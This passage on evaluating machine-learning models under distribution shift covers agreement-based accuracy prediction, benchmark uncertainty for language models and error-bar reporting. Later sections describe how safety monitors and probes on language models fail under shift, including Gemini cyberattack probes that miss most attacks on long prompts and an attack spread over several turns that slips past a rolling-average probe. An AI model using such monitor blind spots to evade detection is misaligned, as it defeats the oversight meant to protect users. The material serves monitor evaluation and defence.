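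Three pairs are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to test whether the relationship is linear. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 models for most shifts and 50 for ImageNet-V2. The last column shows ALine-D's average error in predicting shifted accuracy:

| Shifted test set | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Slopes for accuracy and agreement | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
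| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.84 and 0.86 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.77 and 0.84 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.95 and 0.97 | 2.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.70 and 0.41 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.37 and 0.38 | 5.5 |

Baek and colleagues report an error of 2 points or less where agreement is on the line, but CIFAR-10.2 is a clear exception. Its agreements fit a line almost perfectly, but that line is steeper than the line for accuracy, which nobody could have discovered without labels.

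Saved versions of a single network also worked, with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2, so the pump team could use the method without training dozens of networks. It could not use its ten finished seeds alone, because they all agree with one another about equally often on P and so can't determine a slope. The method is also limited to neural networks, because the agreements of other kinds of model sometimes followed a line with a different slope or intercept from the line for their accuracies.

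### A shared shortcut can pass the check

The match between the two lines is an observed regularity, not a theorem, and it fails for the hum detector. Suppose version A always follows the hum, while B and C follow it except for random mistakes on 5% and 10% of windows. Their accuracies on P are about 98%, 93% and 88%. Each pair agrees equally often on P and at the plant, since the mistakes are equally common in both places. The agreements therefore lie exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0. The method predicts no drop in accuracy, but all three versions are only 50% accurate at the plant.

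*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance without labels, reports that current methods fail when the shift changes the mix of subgroups and a misleading feature is strongly tied to the classes. The failure disappeared when the researchers formed the subgroups from single classes of the PACS dataset, without such a feature. In that test, a method based on agreement had rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

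### When a better ordinary score means a worse shifted one

Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. Models must say whether an image contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained large even after they averaged ten training runs of each model, so differences between seeds don't fully explain it.

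Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relationship on Camelyon17 can even be negative. They produced 1,000 classifiers by taking ten networks trained with different seeds and retraining only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every starting network, more passes raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The retraining seed made little difference.

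A developer who keeps the version with the best ordinary score would therefore tend to choose one that does worse at the new hospital. The drop in accuracy could be large. If a pump network starts by using the bearing signal and gradually switches to the hum, its accuracy rises from 90% to 98% on P but falls from 90% to 50% at the plant, so the version with the best ordinary score is the worst one for the plant. Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, because the training objective conflicts with the goal.

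With ordinary training, the effect on Camelyon17 was small, and close-up plots span only a few percentage points. The effect was obvious with a method that trains 24 classifiers together and pushes them to rely on different features. Some of these classifiers had lower ordinary accuracy but clearly higher accuracy at the new hospital. In several plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with ordinary accuracy and then fell.

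Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the downward trend because of how their models were chosen. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together, the points formed a vertical strip and the trend vanished. Ten finished seeds with nearly equal test scores form the same kind of strip, so the pump team could not tell from them whether higher test scores go with better or worse scores at the plant.

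The expanded 2023 version of the paper, by Teney, Lin and colleagues, reports inverse correlations between ordinary and shifted test scores on four of five further datasets, though some are clearer than others. The trade-off was clear when a model had to classify research abstracts from a later period. On school yearbook portraits, scores on shifted data mostly rose with ordinary test scores, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are, but the examples are enough to show that a positive correlation can't be assumed.

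Mislabelled data can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on ordinary and shifted data negatively correlated. A pump team with doubtful labels has another reason not to assume that a model with higher ordinary accuracy will also do better on shifted data.

### What newer benchmarks and models add

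A strong positive correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy across a whole test set can hide a negative correlation on most of its images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and tested them on 71,433 images from a different source. Across models, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for images on which the relationship reversed, and found a subset of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60. On Camelyon17, they found subsets of 35,000 and 60,000 images from two hospitals with correlations of about −0.3.

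The search was designed to find reversals, so these subsets don't represent a typical new hospital. But Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models they had not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficult images alone don't explain the reversal. For the pump team, a good linear fit over all the plant's windows could hide an operating condition in which detectors with higher ordinary test scores do worse.

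The choice of benchmarks may also make a linear relationship between ordinary and shifted scores look more common than it is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out when a shift can reveal that models rely on misleading features. Such a shift should not produce a strong positive line, but most leading benchmarks do show one, so the researchers conclude that these benchmarks don't test for such features properly. If they are right, the many good fits are weak evidence about a plant where the hum is no longer a useful cue.

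Results for foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, are mixed. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models fine-tuned to answer questions fell on the same accuracy line despite different pretraining, and that the agreement line closely matched it. For image models, estimates can be poor even when a model passes the agreement check. ALine-D's average error was 2% of the true value on CIFAR-10.1 but 15% on corrupted ImageNet photographs, even after the researchers excluded shifts where agreement was poorly correlated.

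Pretraining can also move models to a different line. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models followed the same line as models trained from scratch when tested on satellite images, but a different line when tested on wildlife photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues tested image-text models without training them on the task, and found positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 even on the subsets where the correlation was negative for other models. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the models' developers had not trained them specifically on either the ordinary or the shifted images, or may have included both in the pretraining data, so the usual distinction between P and Q does not apply.

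### Using these methods on a new plant

As a first check, the pump team could plot how often pairs of versions of its network agree at the plant against how often they agree on P, which requires no labels. It could save a dozen versions, from barely trained to finished, which would give 66 pairs. Baek and colleagues treat an R² of at least 0.95 as strong and 0.75 or less as weak, though they chose these limits only for convenience. If the R² is below 0.95, the team should not rely on the estimate.

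If the plot passes, the estimate is still reasonable only under certain conditions:

- The models are neural networks with a wide range of accuracies on P. Networks with different pretraining may need separate lines.
- The unlabelled windows represent what the plant will produce. The team should also make a separate plot for each operating condition that has enough windows.
- The team wants a rough figure for average accuracy. The line can't say which of several equally good seeds to install.
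- The networks do not share a shortcut that fails at the plant.

The team can't test the last condition with the agreement plot, so it needs some labels from the plant. If the method predicts 87% accuracy, a random sample of 100 independent windows should give a score between about 80% and 94%. A score well outside this range means the prediction is wrong. Even 20 labelled windows would reveal the hum detector's failure, because it would get about 10 of them wrong when the method predicts at most one error. If only 2% of the plant's windows are faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain about two faults, so the team should also test the detector on recordings from pumps that technicians have opened and found damaged.

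## Applying the tests to language models and the classifiers that monitor them

The pump team could retrain its detector whenever it wanted another seed. Most people who evaluate a large language model can't retrain it, because its developer trained it once, at great cost, and outsiders can only use it through an online service. Evaluators still write about "seeds" and "shuffles", but they usually mean something different.

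### What a seed changes when the weights are fixed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The sampling seed fixes these draws. A setting called temperature controls how random they are, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. Five runs with different sampling seeds therefore show how much the answers from one set of weights vary. The pump detector has no such randomness once trained, so repeated runs of one network on the same input would give the same output.

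A shuffle usually reorders the questions, or the options in a multiple-choice question. If the evaluator asks each question in a separate conversation, the order of the questions should make no difference. Reordering the options tests whether the model favours a position, such as the first.

| What the evaluator changes | What the spread describes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | Luck in generating an answer | Weights, questions, prompt style, tools |
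| Order of answer options | Preference for a position | Weights, questions, prompt style, tools |
| Wording of the prompt | Dependence on phrasing | Weights, underlying tasks, tools |
| Questions | Luck in which questions the test includes | Weights, source of the questions, prompt style, tools |
| Tools or surrounding software | Dependence on the set-up | Weights, underlying tasks |

The weights are the same in every row. The advantage is that the evaluator tests the model people will use, so luck in training adds no uncertainty about it. But if the developer replaces the model, the old result is only weak evidence about the new one.

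### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

Suppose the plant's maintenance crew wants a language model to answer repair questions. An evaluator asks the model 200 test questions, five times each. The model always gets 130 of them right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 30 right about half the time, for an average accuracy of 72.5%.

The uncertainty in that figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

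Let p_i be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, n the number of questions and K the number of runs. The squared standard errors are

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}$$

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n} + \text{SE}^2_{\text{benchmark}}$$

For the repair questions, the standard error is 0.6 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.9 points for generalized accuracy. Unlimited runs would reduce the first to zero but the second only to 2.8, because every run would use the same 200 questions. The pump team had the same problem when it repeated its cross-validation on the same 1,200 windows.

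Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model beats another can depend on which accuracy the evaluator means.

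Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of the language model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \theta + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

where θ is the language model's ability and b_i is how easy question i is. The evaluator estimates θ and τ from all the answers, then averages p over the whole range of difficulties to get generalized accuracy. With θ = 1 and τ = 2, for example, the model would get 73% on a question of middling difficulty but only 65% on average, since it loses more on hard questions than it can gain on easy ones.

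This method gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, with similar estimates of the accuracy. It is more precise because it makes more assumptions. The version above, for example, assumes that difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting logical fallacies. According to NIST, the models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more between table questions. If the repair model behaved as these models did on the table task, the crew could list the questions it gets wrong and look those up elsewhere. If it behaved as they did on the fallacy task, any answer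 might be wrong on a given day.

Generalized accuracy still measures performance only on questions from P, the source of the test questions. The maintenance crew may attach a long manual, ask follow-up questions, or describe a pump that the question writers never considered. The mix of topics also affects accuracy. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, so a chemistry laboratory should expect lower accuracy than the overall figure even if it asks questions in the same style. An evaluator can't easily correct for the mix of difficulty either, because the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

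### Consistency and robustness are separate measurements

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as changing a customer's booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how consistent agents are over repeated runs and how well they cope with changed conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the study, with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The version published later in 2026 covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

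For consistency, they ran each of T tasks five times and computed

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where p̂_t is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if one run in five differs from the rest. For robustness, they divided accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, and counted any ratio above 1 as 1.

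An agent's consistency across runs doesn't determine its robustness to rephrased requests, or vice versa. An agent that completes the same 70% of tasks on every run has a consistency of 1, but its robustness is only 0.5 if its accuracy falls to 35% when users phrase their requests differently. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task, however the user phrases it, has a robustness of 1 but a consistency of only 0.16. An agent that fails every task on every run also has a consistency of 1, so consistency doesn't measure how well an agent performs.

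Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero where the service allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's computers. They tested three kinds of changes: making tools fail 20% of the time, altering data formats and tool names, and rewording each task in five ways.

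Consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Robustness to failing tools and altered formats was close to the maximum for most models, while robustness to rewording varied widely. Larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones, but smaller models were often just as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be able to solve a task in more ways, so its runs differ more. An evaluator who measured only consistency might therefore rank the models in the wrong order for a customer who needs robustness.

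Measuring consistency over only five runs makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing every task, its true consistency is 0, but five runs would give 0.2 on average. The robustness ratio compares average accuracies, so it stays at 1 if rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail. The high scores when tools fail or formats change may also reflect mild tests, since Rabanser and colleagues tried only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. They used one set of surrounding software per benchmark, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, warns that agent rankings vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the runtime and the judge.

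### Probes that work only near their training data

Developers often add a monitor to a language model, meaning a second system that flags doubtful answers or dangerous requests. One kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the language model computes internally while processing text. Training a probe takes little computing, so evaluators can again use several training seeds, although the underlying language model stays fixed.

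*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* introduced a set of tests called ProbeDrift for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The researchers trained over 2,000 probes. They kept the test questions and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed, and changed the training data in five steps, each meant to be further from the test data than the last.

The score measures how much the remaining answers improve as an evaluator discards the ones the probe rates most doubtful. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. A negative score means the probe tends to rate the better answers as more doubtful. The table shows averages over three sets of short-answer questions, answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The last row is a baseline that needs no training, the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer.

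| Probe | Same dataset | Many other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attention, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Untrained baseline | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

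Three probes tied at 0.63 on familiar data but scored 0.32, 0.08 and −0.36 under the last shift. A developer choosing among them by their in-distribution scores would have had no reason to prefer the first. The untrained baseline beat every probe in the table under every shift. Of the existing methods tested on short answers, only a hybrid that already included the baseline beat it under any shift, scoring 0.59 in the second column. The researchers' own hybrid relies more on the baseline as the data become less familiar. It scored 0.61 in the same column and matched the baseline under the other shifts.

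On long answers, such as summaries, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the baseline scored about zero.

The scores don't fall steadily from left to right. The middle-layer probe did better after training on several datasets from another task than on one dataset from the same task. The researchers acknowledge that their five steps differ in several ways at once, including data variety, answer length and task difficulty. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a probe that passes one shift will pass every shift that looks smaller.

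Other small design choices also had effects that were hidden on familiar data. A probe can use the language model's activity at the last token of an answer or the average over the whole answer. The mean scores of these two methods across two language models were 0.57 and 0.58 on familiar data, but 0.09 and 0.25 after training on another task. Changing the probe's structure made little difference under shift, except that the simplest linear probes could be less robust.

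The researchers also examined why the probes failed on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, the language model's internal activity was partly separated into regions for correct and incorrect answers. A probe trained on another task put the boundary in the wrong place, but a new probe trained on the unfamiliar data could still separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The language model's internal activity therefore still contained information about whether an answer was correct, but represented it differently for different tasks.

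The main results use one seed per probe. An appendix repeats two of the probes with five seeds on one set of science questions:

| Probe | Same dataset | Many other datasets | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

On familiar data the two probes have the same spread, 0.03, and similar averages. Under the second shift, only one remains useful, while the other performs at chance. The wider spread under shift also makes a single seed's score less reliable. For the last-layer probe, the original seed scored −0.33 on the other-task test, far below the five-seed average of −0.02. The negative scores in the main table are probably best treated as no better than chance until someone repeats the tests with more seeds.

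The general drop is much more certain. Averaged over three datasets, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.58 ± 0.01 to 0.22 ± 0.05 when its training data came from another task. The size of the drop depends on how the answers are marked. Under the furthest shift, the probe kept 51% of its original score with the study's usual automatic marking and 66% when another language model judged the answers.

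Earlier papers disagreed about whether probes are robust, partly because of the tests they chose. More than half of the surveyed papers tested only one type of shift, and no two used the same combination of shifted datasets. Their tests also tended to resemble the second column of the main table, where a good probe can still do fairly well.

### What changed in production for Gemini's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Real users send much longer inputs than the short prompts used in training. The harmless long prompts in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

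| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, scored by its highest readings | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention with rolling averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A probe has to combine its readings from every token into one score, and methods that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones. On short prompts, all five probes missed between 8% and 14% of attacks. On long prompts, two missed most attacks. A third missed none but raised an alarm on 44% of harmless prompts, so an evaluator has to measure false alarms as well as missed attacks to notice its failure.

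Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The rolling-average probe performed almost as well without any long training data, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns. No method was best on every kind of data. Google has deployed probes based on this work.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of error rates that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. For the typical probe type, choosing a seed this way instead of using the median seed lowered the loss on the shifted test data by 0.003. Switching from the linear probe to the best type lowered it by nearly 0.04. Seeds mattered much more for some types, including one with a median test loss of 0.076 and a best-seed loss of 0.022. The seed with the lowest validation loss often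 wasn't the best on the test data, because the validation data contained only short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues computed the error bars with a bootstrap. Resampling the 100 seeds directly would keep selecting the same one, so they fitted a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses. They then drew 100 artificial seeds from it, picked the one with the lowest validation loss and recorded its test loss. They repeated this sampling 20,000 times and reported the middle 95% of the results.

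This interval shows how much the test loss might change if the researchers trained another 100 probes and picked the best again. It treats the test prompts as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would come from choosing different prompts. Some test sets are small. The false-alarm rates on harmless conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which implies that there were only 61 conversations. The rolling-average probe raised an alarm on 7 of them, or 11%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 22%.

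The same chart shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acting as the monitor. Its error bar is the reverse of the other monitor's, covering the limited number of test prompts but not variation between runs, because Kramár and colleagues ran it once at temperature zero. The two bars look alike but measure different sources of uncertainty, so their lengths can't be used to compare the monitors' reliability.

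### How quickly an alarm notices a shift

A deployed monitor may receive unfamiliar data without anyone noticing, because correct labels arrive late or never. One remedy is an alarm that detects unusual patterns in the monitor's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests such an alarm on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts.

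Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted source, such as paraphrased requests or a mixture of languages. The alarm compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed batch from the start of the stream, and went off when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions passed a threshold. The experiment covered five kinds of shift and used 20 seeds for each combination of classifier, shift and batch size, for a total of 800 streams. The seed changed the stream but not the classifiers.

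The alarm eventually went off in all 800 streams. In 694 of them it waited until the shift had begun and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. Leong then calculated what accounted for the differences in delay among these 694:

| Source of variation in the delay | Share |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 24.8% |
| Type of shift | 23.9% |
| Combination of classifier and shift | 18.6% |
| Everything else, including seed and batch size | 32.8% |

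The classifier and the type of shift together explain almost half of the variation. Leong did not estimate the seed's share separately, but it can't exceed the 32.8% in the last row. The share for the combination is doubtful because it dropped to 2–3% when Leong filled in estimates for the 106 excluded streams.

The average delays still show why an evaluator should test each pairing of classifier and shift. After a switch to paraphrased requests, the alarm took an average of 28 prompts to go off with the classifier DeBERTa and 70 with Llama Guard. Another shift reversed the order, with 37 prompts for DeBERTa and 28 for Llama Guard. Running twenty more seeds with one classifier and one shift would not have revealed this reversal.

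The experiment measured how fast the alarm responded, not how accurate the classifiers were. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the alarm could respond to the change in proportions even if the classifier was still right about every prompt. For DeBERTa, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from several sources, as they would in ordinary use.

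### Checks before relying on a monitor

An evaluator should ask the developer for the following:

- Error rates for each condition expected in use, such as long prompts, several turns of conversation, other languages and new topics. The developer should set the alarm threshold beforehand on separate data and report missed cases and false alarms at that threshold. A ranking score such as AUC isn't enough, because a monitor can rank long prompts well and still flag nearly all of them.
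- The same results for a simple alternative that needs no training. If the alternative does better under the expected shifts, the probe's higher score on familiar data is a poor reason to install it.
- Results for several training seeds under each shift, plus a test of the exact copy that will go into use. If the developer updates the language model, its internal activity may change, so the probe needs testing again even if nobody has touched it.
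- Enough independent test cases in each condition. If a monitor misses none of 60 attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 5%.
- The expected number of false alarms in real traffic. Suppose one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack. At the error rates of Gemini's rolling-average probe, a million prompts would produce about 97 correct alarms and 12,300 false ones, so the operator would need a second check that can handle that volume.
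- A plan for labelling a random sample of real traffic at regular intervals, including prompts that the monitor did not flag. Without those, nobody can estimate how many cases it misses. An alarm on the monitor's scores can prompt an extra round of labelling, provided that the developer sets its threshold using the full variety of harmless traffic.

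## Reporting the spread and reading other people's reports

From its 50 cross-validation scores, the pump team could print any of these figures after "95.0%", and the arithmetic would be right each time:

| Printed | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| ± 0.2 | Uncorrected standard error of the 50 fold scores |
| ± 0.3 | Standard deviation of the ten repeat means |
| ± 0.4 | Uncorrected 95% interval |
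| ± 0.7 | Corrected standard error |
| ± 1.4 | Standard deviation of the 50 fold scores |
| ± 1.5 | Corrected 95% interval |

The largest is more than seven times the smallest, and the sign alone gives a reader no way to tell them apart.

### What belongs beside a plus-or-minus sign

A reader needs five facts to interpret the figure. For the team's ± 0.3 they are:

| Fact | The pump team's answer |
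|---|---|
| What changed between runs | The division of the windows into folds |
| What stayed fixed | The 1,200 windows, 12 operating conditions, labels and training seed |
| Number of runs | Ten repeats of 5-fold cross-validation |
| Type of figure | Standard deviation of the repeat means |
| Independent unit | The recording, for a claim about known conditions; the condition, for a claim about new ones |

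The last fact is the easiest to leave out, because the number of rows in a dataset looks like a sample size. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Suleiman and colleagues audited an earlier leak-detection study that gave a count of 1,647, but these were single pressure readings, 61 from each of 27 recordings.

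Baygin and colleagues also think it is not enough for authors to say they used 10-fold cross-validation. They want authors to report the class counts, how they handled missing data, how they averaged the scores, and which part of the data each preparation step used.

### The NeurIPS checklist

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist that reviewers see with the paper. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reprints the checklist's guidelines on error bars. Authors should state which sources of variation the bars capture, such as the train/test split or the initialisation, explain the calculation and its assumptions, and specify whether the bars show standard deviation or standard error. Symmetric bars shouldn't extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

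Most of this detail was added in 2024. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes the 2023 version, in which authors only had to say whether they had reported error bars or other information about statistical significance. Its example of a source of variation was the random seed. Recht thinks it is good to check whether a randomised algorithm gives stable results, but he calls the additions "statistics creep".

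The additions are useful but not enough to support a claim about deployment. Authors have to name what they varied but don't have to list what they held fixed, so a paper that varies only the seed can comply fully.

*Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (2026), a study of heavy-rainfall prediction, states clearly where its reported spread comes from. A table for Florida gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, and the checklist answer lists the seeds and attributes the variation to initialisation and random steps in training. The answer also calls the main findings "statistically robust", which is true with respect to randomness in training but not to rainfall in another region.

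*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) instead uses bands of 1.96 standard errors around the mean of 20 independent runs. The checklist answer gives the statistic and the number of runs, but not what changed between runs. For the same variation between runs, this band is less than half as wide as a band of one standard deviation (1.96/√20 = 0.44), so comparing the two papers' error bars by eye would be misleading.

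Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computing required, according to a copy of the instructions in *paper information checklist*. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "no" for error bars, although it reports each method's average and best result over three seeds. Printing all three scores would have required no more training and, with so few runs, would have been more informative than a standard deviation.

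### How often papers report uncertainty

The best recent figures on how often papers report variability come from medical imaging. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours) from the 2023 MICCAI conference. It found that 54.8% reported no variability and only one gave confidence intervals. About a fifth gave a standard deviation, but 61.7% of those did not explain how they had computed it.

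Not saying what a standard deviation was computed over is a particular problem in this field because it may describe variation between images rather than between seeds. A standard deviation of 0.10 over patients' images means the model does much better on some patients than on others, whereas 0.10 over seeds would mean training is unstable.

Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the missing confidence intervals for 77 of the papers. The median interval was 0.03 wide on a quality scale from 0 to 1, about three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up. In 64.9% of these papers, the runner-up's average fell inside the best method's interval. They had to infer most standard deviations from the average scores, but this approach worked well on data from 56 earlier competitions.

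A follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), added 126 classification papers from the same conference. More than 80% of all the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers tested the difference for statistical significance. The median classification test set had 500 images and the median improvement in accuracy was 0.01, or five images. The researchers estimate that 86% of classification papers had more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming superiority. Showing an improvement of 0.01 would take at least eight times as many images. These estimates depend on how often two methods are right about the same images, which the papers rarely report, but the conclusion held across a range of plausible values.

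*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval.

Figures for general machine-learning conferences are older. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a report on NeurIPS 2019, where, for 36% of papers, authors judged that error bars did not apply to their results.

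Tests on outside data are also uncommon in much of medicine, though the share varies widely between topics:

- Dental imaging: 2 of 61 studies, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026).
- Brain imaging for dementia and cognitive impairment: under 10%, according to *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging* (2025). Five further studies had several datasets but pooled them instead of testing on one they had kept apart.
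- Type 2 diabetes: 11 of 47, according to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (2026).
- Antimicrobial resistance: 36 studies, or 45%, according to *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026).
- Ulcerative colitis: 14 of 30, according to *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025).

In the ulcerative colitis review, only six of the 30 studies did both internal and external tests, so the pooled AUCs for the two kinds of test mostly describe different models. The external AUC was higher (0.87, compared with 0.83 for internal tests), but this is weak evidence against the usual drop. To measure a drop, researchers have to score the same model on both kinds of data.

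### What reporting guidelines require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting medical prediction models. It defines internal validation as evaluating a model on the population used to develop it, including by cross-validation, so all 50 of the pump team's scores are internal. Baygin and colleagues call a test "external" when it uses another population or setting, and "internal" when it uses any rearrangement of one development dataset. By that definition, even the tests on left-out operating conditions are internal, although each condition was new to the network.

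Collins and colleagues want evaluation data to represent the people the model is intended for. They prefer "evaluation" to "validation" and write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". The warning is sensible, because a test covers particular people at a particular time, but "validated" sounds permanent.

Researchers can use TRIPOD+AI when writing a report and PROBAST+AI when assessing one. PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* lists what assessors check under analysis, including sample size, validation strategy,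 data leakage and overfitting. Assessors rate applicability separately, which matters for deployment because a study can be free of bias for its own patients and still be of little use to a different clinic.

For language models, the main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST released for comment in January 2026 and announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. As quoted in Princeton University's comment, the draft names two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions, which NIST AI 800-3 separates statistically. The draft also warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment, even though changing these can shift the results. It recommends qualifying claims about the results.

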